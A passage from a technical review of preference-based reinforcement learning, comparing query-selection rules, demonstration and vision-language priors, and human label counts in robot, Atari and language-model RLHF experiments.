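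The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with 250 comparisons on four and 1,000 on the other two. The teacher made no mistakes, and each method had five runs. *SENIOR* reports that adding its method to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, and adding it to Meta-Reward-Net raised the rate from 54% to 97%. On a door-locking task, the Meta-Reward-Net version reached nearly 100% with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

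Selection alone and exploration alone each improved on Meta-Reward-Net. Selection mattered most for locking the door, and exploration for pressing a handle. In the same experiments QPA averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE, so its large gains on walking robots didn't carry over to these tasks.

SENIOR's rule assumes that clips with more hand movement are more worth judging. That is reasonable for opening doors and windows, but it would hinder learning a task such as holding a cup still.

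For the four real-world tasks, the researchers trained agents in simulations modeled on their laboratory, then tried the best policy from each method's runs 20 times on a physical robot arm without further training. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | Meta-Reward-Net | Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE | QPA | SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 50% | 55% | 40% | 30% | 85% |
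| Close a door | 45% | 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Open a box | 30% | 35% | 55% | 35% | 90% |
| Close a box | 10% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 60% |

In simulation, all of these policies had opened the door at least 95% of the time, so the gaps in the first row appeared only on the physical arm. The gaps suggest that SENIOR's best policy handled imprecise measurements of the door's position better. They provide little evidence about labels, since nobody compared clips of the physical robot.

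### Only clips that exist

Every rule tested on PEBBLE can only choose from clips the agent has already produced. A rule that keeps one candidate pair in ten can raise the share of useful questions at most tenfold. That is plenty if one pair in five is useful, but if only one in 10,000 is, even a perfect rule yields just one useful question in every 1,000.

In the ten-choice task from the earlier calculations, drawing 5,000 candidate pairs instead of 500 raises the chance that at least one run succeeds from about 0.1% to about 1%. Even if a run succeeds, the rule might not select it. Training a reward model only on ties doesn't teach it to score success differently from failure, so an ensemble of such models might not disagree about the successful run.

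Sadigh and colleagues avoid this limit by synthesizing their questions. Their algorithm computes new trajectories that obey a car's known dynamics, so the questions can include maneuvers that no car has yet made. On a driving task, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose or synthesize their questions. An agent that starts from nothing has no such model of its body, and even with one, it would first have to find a sequence of torques that makes the robot stand.

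The guarantees for experimental design have the same gap, since they assume a planner that can reach any behavior the algorithm selects for a query. In practice, new behavior has to come from the agent's own exploration. Hu and colleagues found that QPA did worse when they removed the part of SAC that encourages varied actions, without changing the rule for choosing queries.

### Close calls and an error-free teacher

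Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely to be best, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Each answer from an error-free teacher would halve the range, and ten would narrow it to about one centimeter per second, but a person can't tell the two speeds apart.

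With an error-free teacher, the rules also become equivalent in theory. If every candidate reward function predicts the answer with certainty, the teacher's uncertainty is zero, and entropy, volume removal and information gain all favor the question that splits the candidates in half. On a benchmark with such a teacher, a rule loses no score for selecting questions that people would find impossible to answer.

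People in the *CLARIFY* study skipped or mislabeled most of the clip pairs selected by disagreement, whereas an error-free teacher would have answered every one correctly. *SENIOR* reports that, on two of its tasks, making 10% of the answers wrong sharply reduced the success of both its own selection rule and QPA.

SENIOR selects clips with distinct movements partly so that people can compare them easily, but the simulated teacher in its main experiments never errs, so easier comparisons make no difference to the results. The gains must come from other effects, such as leaving out clips in which nothing happens. The benefit could be larger with human teachers, but these experiments don't measure it.

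Even B-Pref's Skip and Equal teachers are unrealistically discerning when the agent is at its worst, because their thresholds fall when its performance does. If a nearly random agent averages 20 points per episode, the Equal teacher calls a tie only when two clips differ by less than 0.1 points. It will therefore prefer one clip of twitching to another when a person would call them the same.

Hu and colleagues ran a small test with human answers. Two of the researchers gave 100 labels for the running cheetah, and QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. They could skip pairs that were too hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count toward the 100. If they skipped as often as the people in *CLARIFY* did under disagreement sampling, they would have watched about 190 pairs to give 100 labels.

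## Experiments that add prior knowledge and count the labels saved

Selection rules can only pick from clips that the agent has already produced. Prior knowledge can help from the first session, either by shaping the agent's behavior so that the first clips show something relevant, or by shaping the reward model so that it gives sensible scores after very few answers. The most direct way to measure how much a prior helps is to train agents on the same tasks with and without it.

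### Atari games with and without an expert's help

Ibarz and colleagues ran this comparison on nine Atari games. Six also appear in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, and the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are especially hard to explore. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. At 15 steps a second, the recordings range from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert.

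Training with these demonstrations had four stages:

1. The agent learned to imitate the expert. The imitation loss pushes the Q-function's estimate for the expert's action above its estimate for every other action by a fixed margin.
2. The imitating agent played, and the teacher compared pairs of clips from its games.
3. The reward model trained on the answers, and the agent then practiced on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards.
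4. The agent played for 50 million steps while the teacher answered further questions at a falling rate. The demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer and the imitation loss stayed in force throughout.

Other agents learned only from comparisons, starting from random behavior, or only from imitation. A simulated teacher labeled 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons, and each setup was run three times. In one version, the algorithm also paired each of the first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the winner. With 6,800 comparisons, this added 1,000 labels without any work for the teacher.

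The table gives approximate average scores. The learned-reward columns use the full budget of 6,800 comparisons, and the fourth column includes the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
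| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | Little gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Demonstrations made a large difference on four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress at any label budget. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better with 1,133 comparisons than agents without demonstrations did with 6,800. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, significantly improved performance, and half worked about as well as the full set.

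On most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. On Enduro they hurt performance, because the expert played worse than the agents and the imitation loss kept pulling the agents back toward the expert's play. When Ibarz and colleagues phased this loss out during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, a good starting policy wasn't enough, and the agent needed the expert's guidance throughout training.

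Demonstrations alone also usually did worse than demonstrations combined with comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the algorithm also used the automatic labels.

### Labels saved and hours saved

Demonstrations take time too, so the saving in labels overstates the saving in human effort. At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take 9.1 hours. For Qbert, 1,133 comparisons take 1.5 hours and the demonstrations another 1.4, for a total of 2.9 hours. The number of labels falls by 83%, but human time falls by only 68%. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. That estimate doesn't count the time the expert had spent learning to play.

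The sixfold saving on Qbert also depends on an oddly low score from the full-budget agents, which makes them easy to beat. Without demonstrations, agents averaged 7,800 points with 3,400 comparisons but only 5,800 with the full 6,800. More labels shouldn't make an agent worse, and each setup had only three runs, so the drop is probably noise.

When contractors replaced the simulated teacher, agents with demonstrations scored about the same on most games. They did better on BeamRider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, although each human result comes from a single run. Simulating label errors at the contractors' rate of 5% to 10% had little effect on most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where few pairs contain any reward and each correct label matters more.

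Some of the damage came from the annotators' deliberate choices. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Their preference for apparent exploration also backfired, through the "reward pits" mentioned earlier. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently than these attempts to reward it.

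### How much of the failure belongs to exploration

Ibarz and colleagues chose Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents do very badly in them without demonstrations, citing earlier work on agents that learn from the game's own score. A random agent seldom scores any points in these games, so it learns almost as little from the true score as from a teacher who calls every pair a tie. The results for these two games therefore don't show that comparisons are a poor way to teach.

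Separating the two causes requires four kinds of agent, because agents with and without demonstrations must each be trained on comparisons and on the true score. Their study has no agents that learn from the true score without demonstrations. Results from the other three kinds still suggest that exploration was the main obstacle in these two games. With demonstrations, agents trained on comparisons reached 65% of the true-score result in Montezuma's Revenge and exceeded it in Private Eye. In Hero they reached only a third of it, so learning the reward from comparisons lowered scores substantially there, even with an expert's help.

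Qbert seems a cleaner test because agents could make progress in it without demonstrations. But Christiano and colleagues' agents, which used an on-policy algorithm, scored about 13,000 on Qbert with 5,500 simulated comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' agents, which used an off-policy algorithm, scored only slightly more, 14,000, with demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 comparisons. The demonstrations may therefore have made up for a weakness in the off-policy algorithm as well as for a lack of labels.

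### What demonstrations are worth in theory

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove how the value of demonstrations grows with their number. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates an expert and estimates how the environment works from the same recordings. It then draws a boundary around the imitating policy that is wide enough to contain the expert's true policy with high probability. The agent explores only inside that boundary, where it picks pairs of policies that differ in ways the teacher hasn't yet judged. With n demonstrations and T comparisons, the regret is at most of order

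$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any of the states it ever visits. For 1,000 comparisons, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 cuts the first term by about 60% and the second by 90%. In experiments on discrete and continuous control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or comparisons alone.

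The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. On a game like Enduro, where the expert is mediocre, the boundary could exclude the policies that are better than the expert's.

Demonstrations can help interpret preference labels as well as guide behavior. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches each step of a compared clip with the most similar step in the demonstrations. It uses the similarity to set how much of the teacher's preference that step accounts for, whereas the usual formula credits every step equally. On robot-arm tasks, with a few demonstrations and a few hundred labels, the method outperformed imitation alone, comparisons alone and earlier combinations of the two in most cases. But the agents learned from recorded data, so the experiments don't test exploration from a random start.

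In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people each taught a robot using ten comparisons per task. After those ten answers, the learner earned significantly more reward if it had started with an informed prior about the reward than if it had started with an uninformed one. People rated the physical demand of answering comparisons at 3.8 on average, while a separate group that corrected the robot by moving its arm by hand rated that at 31.7. An hour of demonstrating on a physical robot may therefore take more effort than an hour of comparing clips.

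### Reward models that have seen similar tasks

A prior can also come from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the reward model and leave the policy random, so their prior enters through judgment. They use meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt well to a new task after a few training steps. If ψ stands for those weights and $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the comparisons from old task i, each update is

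$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

The inner expression is one training step on task i, and the outer loss measures how well the adapted weights predict the comparisons. On a new task, the algorithm returns to the pretrained weights after every labeling session and adapts them again to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previous session's weights worked less well.

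The experiments tested the method on six robot-arm tasks, with a simulated teacher, five runs and a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget for each task. The method succeeded almost every time on nearly all of the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same reduced budgets. On three of the tasks, halving the label budget further made almost no difference to the method's results.

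The twentyfold saving is probably overstated. It assumes PEBBLE needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments 5,000 comparisons of longer clips were enough. Hejna and Sadigh also left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which may partly explain why PEBBLE failed with few labels. The evidence for a saving is stronger on a running task in which the robot had to match a new target speed. After pretraining on ten other speeds, their method needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000.

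Pretraining also requires labels. The robot-arm experiments used ten old tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in all. A program computed these comparisons from the tasks' known rewards, but a person would need at least 1,250 hours to make them. The method makes sense when those rewards already exist, or when the pretraining will be reused for so many new tasks that it adds few labels per task.

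With human teachers, the prior also made the questions easier to answer. The pretrained reward model drew the robot arm toward objects early on, which made the clips easier to tell apart, so the teacher skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes. A prior on the reward therefore soon shapes behavior too. The main human test had one experienced teacher and two runs per task. In a further test, four people gave 48 answers each to teach a simulated arm to reach a target, and all four got better results with the pretrained model. Performance fell when a teacher's answers matched the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

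A prior from old tasks can also be wrong for a new one. To close a door, PEBBLE's agent slammed the arm into it, while the pretrained reward model encouraged its agent to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the old ones.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, put the knowledge from old tasks into the policy instead. Their agent first learns how to behave across a family of tasks, so it needs the teacher's comparisons only to identify the intended task. This takes far less information than learning a reward from scratch. Their method also chooses questions that still identify the task when some answers are wrong.

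### Random behavior as an example of failure

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* uses a much cheaper prior, the assumption that random behavior is bad. Its method, SDP, works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for 50,000 steps, and the algorithm gives every step the lowest possible reward, usually zero.
2. The reward model trains on these labels.
3. The steps go into the agent's replay buffer, and the agent trains on them while collecting new experience.
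4. The teacher starts comparing clips, but only from the new experience.

The prior therefore shapes both the reward model and the agent's early behavior, and the teacher doesn't have to label the random clips. In tests with a simulated teacher, the study added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks each, with five runs. Final performance or learning speed improved significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations, and neither got significantly worse in any. The table gives the final results for PEBBLE, as returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the rest.

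| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah, running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Lock a door | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Open a window | 200 | 34% | 54% |

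PEBBLE also received the 50,000 random steps, without the zero labels, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. But the label budgets were equal, so the table shows that SDP performs better with the same number of labels, not how many labels it saves. PEBBLE also did worse here than in Hu and colleagues' experiments. With 100 comparisons on the walker, it reached 174 here and 389 there, both below the 490 it reached with SDP.

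Further tests suggest that the reward model has to learn from real movements, since pretraining it to output zero for random numbers worked much less well. SDP also failed when the supposedly bad data came from a fully trained agent, because it then labeled good behavior as worthless. A task such as keeping still, where random behavior is often acceptable, could cause a milder version of the same problem.

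SDP has stronger evidence from human teachers than most of these methods. Sixteen participants, most with a background in AI, taught agents a pendulum task with 40 comparisons or a cart-and-pole task with 48. Each taught one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better in final performance or learning speed. Of the 45 preference-learning papers surveyed in the same study, fewer than half had tested their algorithm on anyone other than the authors.

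### A learned model of the environment

UBP2 learns a model of its environment while it learns the task. MoP-RL (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*) learns one beforehand, from random actions or exploration for novelty. The teacher then compares imagined trajectories that the planner generates while it searches for good actions, so the robot doesn't have to perform them. Like UBP2's planner, MoP-RL's improves its action sequences round by round, and two sequences from different rounds look different enough to compare.

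The environment model contains no information about what the teacher wants, but MoP-RL can add some from a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, runs that policy inside the model with varying amounts of random noise, and assumes that less noise means better behavior. It can then generate and label as many comparisons as necessary to train the reward model before the teacher answers any.

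In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, or after 18 with two demonstrations, while PEBBLE needed 200. These counts exclude the initial exploration, which took 1,000 runs for MoP-RL and 150 for PEBBLE, so MoP-RL used about three times as many runs in total. MoP-RL's model is worthwhile here only if it is reused for several tasks or users. When the agent saw the maze through images, MoP-RL used fewer runs overall than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. With 1,000 comparisons, it succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

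All methods got the same number of labels in each of these tests, so the tests show a saving in environment steps but don't measure any saving in labels. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, though it skipped pairs that were too close. None of the tests checked whether people can judge imagined clips as well as real ones, and an inaccurate model could show them movements that the robot can't make.

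### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model is a network trained on both images and text, so it already connects a sentence such as "open the door" with what an open door looks like. The simplest way to use one is to compute the reward from it directly, without any comparisons. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with CLIP, which turns images and sentences into lists of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the current image and a description of the goal. Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards, and a simulated humanoid learned its tasks only with the largest public version.

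In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a large vision-language model acts as the teacher. It receives a description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's experience, and picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. The policy and the reward model both start from random weights, so prior knowledge enters only through the teacher's labels. The method needs no human labels, but querying the vision-language model many times is slow and expensive.

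Hybrid methods use a lightweight model to label most pairs and a better teacher to label the rest. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) builds such a method, ROVED, on PEBBLE. A CLIP-like model labels every pair, and the algorithm checks each label against the reward model's prediction. It measures disagreement as −log p, where p is the probability the reward model assigns to the label.

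Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 3. If the reward model gives the label a probability of 90%, the disagreement is 0.11 and the algorithm keeps the label. At 2%, the disagreement is 3.9 and the algorithm reverses the label. At 30%, it is 1.2, and the pair may go to the teacher if the budget allows. The teacher's answers also train two small layers on top of the CLIP-like model, which improves that model's later labels.

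On robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched or beat PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the teacher. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the adapted model on related tasks, the cumulative saving rose to between 75% and 90%. These are among the largest label savings measured directly, but they start from high budgets. If a task needs 10,000 comparisons, an 80% saving leaves 2,000, which is still two to three hours of work. Reversing labels also carries the same risk as SURF's pseudo-labels, because a confidently wrong reward model can reverse a correct label.

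*Preference VLM* (2025) reports label savings of up to 50% with a very similar design, and of 75% on related tasks. It also tested the filtered labels without human feedback and found them too noisy to match training with it. Newer models may do better, since CLIP's rewards improved with model size.

Much of the recent work changes what the model has to judge. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks for ratings instead of comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) uses whole videos, on the grounds that a single image shows too little of how the robot moves. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the model ranks a group of images, so one ranking of five images contains ten comparisons. Its experiments used tasks whose completion is easy to see and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, which suggests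 that these models still depend heavily on clear images.

Two other methods avoid the random start. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains a policy directly on a vision-language model's comparisons of recorded behavior. The method worked on real robots even when the recordings were far from perfect. *VLP* (2025) trains a dedicated model to compare robot videos for a given instruction, so it can label clips for new tasks.

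For an agent that starts from random behavior, a vision-language teacher makes answers easier to get but does not improve the clips it judges. In the ten-choice task, such a teacher could judge a million random runs and find the one that succeeds, but the agent would still have to make all million runs.

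## Label counts from language-model training

Published label totals are mostly larger for language models than for randomly initialized robots, often by a factor of ten or more, even though pretraining gives language models a behavioral prior that the robots lack. A pretrained language model can write readable text before anyone has labeled anything.

### From 5,000 labels to 1.4 million

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels per style to teach GPT-2 to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid description, and raising the number to 10,000 or 20,000 made little difference. For summaries of news articles or Reddit posts, they used up to 60,000 labels per dataset. Each label was a choice of the best of four texts, which can carry up to 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two.

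Training on the 60,000 labels had an unintended result: the news summarizer almost always copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained and monitored their labelers much more closely. They collected 64,832 comparisons for the single task of summarizing Reddit posts.

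The next datasets covered almost anything a user might ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the rankings contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The number of pairs overstates the information in the rankings, because ranking A above B and B above C implies that A ranks above C. A ranking of nine responses carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry.

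For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and another 44,000 comparisons from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reported 1,418,091 human comparisons for its chat models.

The table sets these totals beside the robot and Atari budgets from earlier sections.

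| Experiment | Labels | Tasks covered | What the teacher compares | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 per task | 8, trained separately | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | Random weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | 7, trained separately | Two clips of 1.7 seconds | Random weights |
| PEBBLE, walking and running | 400–1,400 per task | 3, trained separately | Two short clips | Random weights, then label-free exploration |
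| PEBBLE, robot arm | 2,500–50,000 per task | 6, trained separately | Two short clips | Random weights, then label-free exploration |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 per style | 2, trained separately | Four continuations of a story | GPT-2, further trained on books |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Up to 60,000 per dataset | 2, trained separately | Four summaries | GPT-2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 1 | Two summaries | Language model trained on human-written summaries |
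| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings | Ten categories of request | Four to nine responses | GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 demonstrations |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic | About 162,000 | Open-ended conversation | Two replies | Language model trained to act as if prompted with sample dialogues |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Open-ended conversation | Two replies | Llama 2 trained on public instruction data and 27,540 demonstrations |

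Even these counts vary between papers. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons in the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, almost three times the number they reported.

### How far AI has replaced the labelers

The figures in the table are now dated, and AI systems were already replacing some human labelers before *Llama 2* appeared. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by humans and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all made by a model, so AI supplied 57% of the labels.

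Research datasets from 2026 mix the two sources in several ways. *RightDiff* (2026) takes pairs from four public collections and has a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5, write criteria and a verdict for each pair. It discards pairs whose verdict contradicts the collection's own label, which leaves about 109,000. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 labeled pairs, 12,000 of which also have critiques derived from human ones. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model does all the judging, which makes it practical to compare many ways of choosing pairs.

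An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a human one. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabeled 155,577 pairs that people had already judged, with ties removed. It agreed with the human label 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the entropy formula, such a label carries only about 0.1 bits of information about the person's answer.

Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement between people. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Ten AI labels can cost less than one human label, but if they share the same bias, they are less useful than ten independent labels.

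None of these research datasets shows how many human labels go into today's largest commercial models.

### What the larger totals pay for

*Llama 2* used about 2,000 times as many comparisons as Christiano and colleagues used for one robot. Raw counts therefore can't show that a prior saves labels, and taken alone they suggest that training with a prior takes more labels.

Much of the difference in label counts comes from the range of behavior learned. Each robot learned one behavior from its 700 labels, while a single InstructGPT model learned to brainstorm, rewrite, summarize, classify and answer questions. The model needed 33,207 rankings if following instructions counts as one task, or one ranking per task if each prompt counts separately. Neither count is fairly comparable with the count for a robot that only has to walk.

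The style tasks are a closer match because each has one narrow goal, but even they took 5,000 labels, and results got worse with fewer. One reason may be that the cheerfulness of a text is more complicated than the forward speed of a robot. The robot rewards were polynomials with at most a few hundred coefficients. Ziegler and colleagues also ran a test in which the "true reward" was a neural network that recognizes positive product reviews. An error-free simulated labeler picked the continuation that the network scored highest. Training on these choices took 20,000 to 60,000 queries to nearly match the results of training directly on the network's scores.

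Language-model training also uses labels to learn finer distinctions. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so the last 32,000 labels added roughly one point. In *Llama 2*, accuracy was still rising with more than a million comparisons.

Language-model labels also take longer to give. Stiennon and colleagues write that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes or more, compared with three to five seconds for a clip of a robot. The gap between robots and language models would therefore be even wider if measured in hours instead of labels.

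### What the totals leave out

A comparison count measures only part of the human data that a language model learns from, and a robot that starts from random weights has no equivalent of the rest. Before collecting any comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues trained their model on roughly 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. For InstructGPT and *Llama 2*, people wrote full answers as demonstrations, which takes much more work than choosing between answers. All of these models had first learned from enormous amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes.

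Anthropic's count leaves out some comparisons as well. Bai and colleagues asked workers how strongly they preferred one reply to the other and dropped every answer at the weakest level, even though the workers had to read those pairs too.

The prior also improves the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all built their reward models from a language model, and *Llama 2* did the same so that the reward model would have the chat model's knowledge. A labeler who rejects a rude reply therefore doesn't have to teach the reward model what the words mean. Hejna and Sadigh gained a similar advantage in robotics by pretraining their reward models.

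### A reply from a random policy

The clearest way to see what the prior contributes is to remove it. GPT-2 writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. A policy that picks every token uniformly at random writes a given 20-token reply with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}257}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-94}$$

or about once in 10⁹⁴ tries. This is the ten-choice task again, with twice as many steps and thousands of times as many options at each.

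Many different replies may be good, but even if 100 different tokens were acceptable at every position, a random policy would produce an acceptable reply only once in 10⁵⁴ tries.

Partial credit isn't enough here, unlike in the ten-choice task. Suppose the teacher has one reply in mind and gives credit for each correct token in the correct place. The 1,000 random replies in 500 comparisons would contain, on average, about 0.4 correct tokens in total, so most likely every pair would be a tie.

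Suppose a pretrained model picks an acceptable token 90% of the time at each position. About 12% of its replies are acceptable throughout, and about 107 of the 500 pairs contain one acceptable reply and one flawed one. The prior reduces the coverage coefficient, here the number of draws needed to find an acceptable reply, from 10⁵⁴ to about eight.

The prior also supplies most of the information. Specifying one 20-token reply among all possible ones takes 312 bits, so doing this separately for each of InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts would take about 10 million bits. Error-free rankings of nine responses per prompt would provide at most 614,000 bits, or 6% of that. A learner without a prior could need fewer than 10 million bits if it learned what good replies have in common, such as spelling, grammar and facts. But it would have to learn all of that from the rankings, whereas GPT-3 had already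 learned much of it from text.

InstructGPT shows that a few labels can generalize widely when the pretrained model already contains the relevant knowledge. More than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it was code, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could summarize and answer questions about code.

### When early labels are enough

Christiano and colleagues' robots did poorly when they received all their labels at the start of training. Ziegler and colleagues ran almost the same test on language models, training one on 5,000 labels of the original GPT-2's continuations and another on 5,000 labels collected throughout training. People preferred each model half the time for cheerfulness, and the split for description was 48% to 52%.

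Early labels were enough because GPT-2's first continuations already included both cheerful and gloomy ones, and because the KL penalty kept the trained model close to the text people had judged. This may be the best direct evidence in these studies of how a prior affects labeling, because the two conditions used the same number of labels and differed only in when the labels were collected.

People compared summaries from two models, each trained with 60,000 labels. They preferred the model that kept receiving new labels during training over the one whose labels were all collected beforehand on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although differences between training runs could explain part of this.

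Bai and colleagues found that labels collected later in training helped with open-ended conversation. They trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons of replies from the initial model, and a second on 44,000 comparisons split evenly among replies from the initial model, replies that an early reward model ranked best of several, and replies from models already trained on preferences. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Early labels eventually become inadequate for both language models and robots, but a language model can improve much more before it needs new ones.

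### Choosing which replies to compare

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that most language-model training explores passively. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether choosing the replies more carefully reduces the number of labels needed.

For every prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate replies, and an algorithm picked two to compare. The teacher was a simulated one, built from the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, so unlike the error-free teacher in most robot experiments, it made mistakes on close pairs. The study compared four ways of choosing:

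- **Passive** sampling takes two replies at random.
- **Boltzmann** exploration favors replies with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** picks the pair with the most ensemble disagreement, here among ten reward models.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and takes its favorite reply, then draws again until another model favors a different one.

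Suppose two reward models score three replies. The first gives them 5, 4 and 0, and the second gives them 4, 5 and 3. Both models rank the third reply last, but they differ widely on how much worse it is. The first model gives the first reply a 99% chance of beating the third, and the second model gives it 73%. Infomax might use labels on that kind of disagreement whenever it is the largest available. Double Thompson sampling compares the first two replies, because each is ranked first by one of the models.

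In results averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed roughly 3,000 queries to match the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it keeps refining estimates for replies already known to be poor. Hu and colleagues criticized selection rules for robots on much the same grounds.

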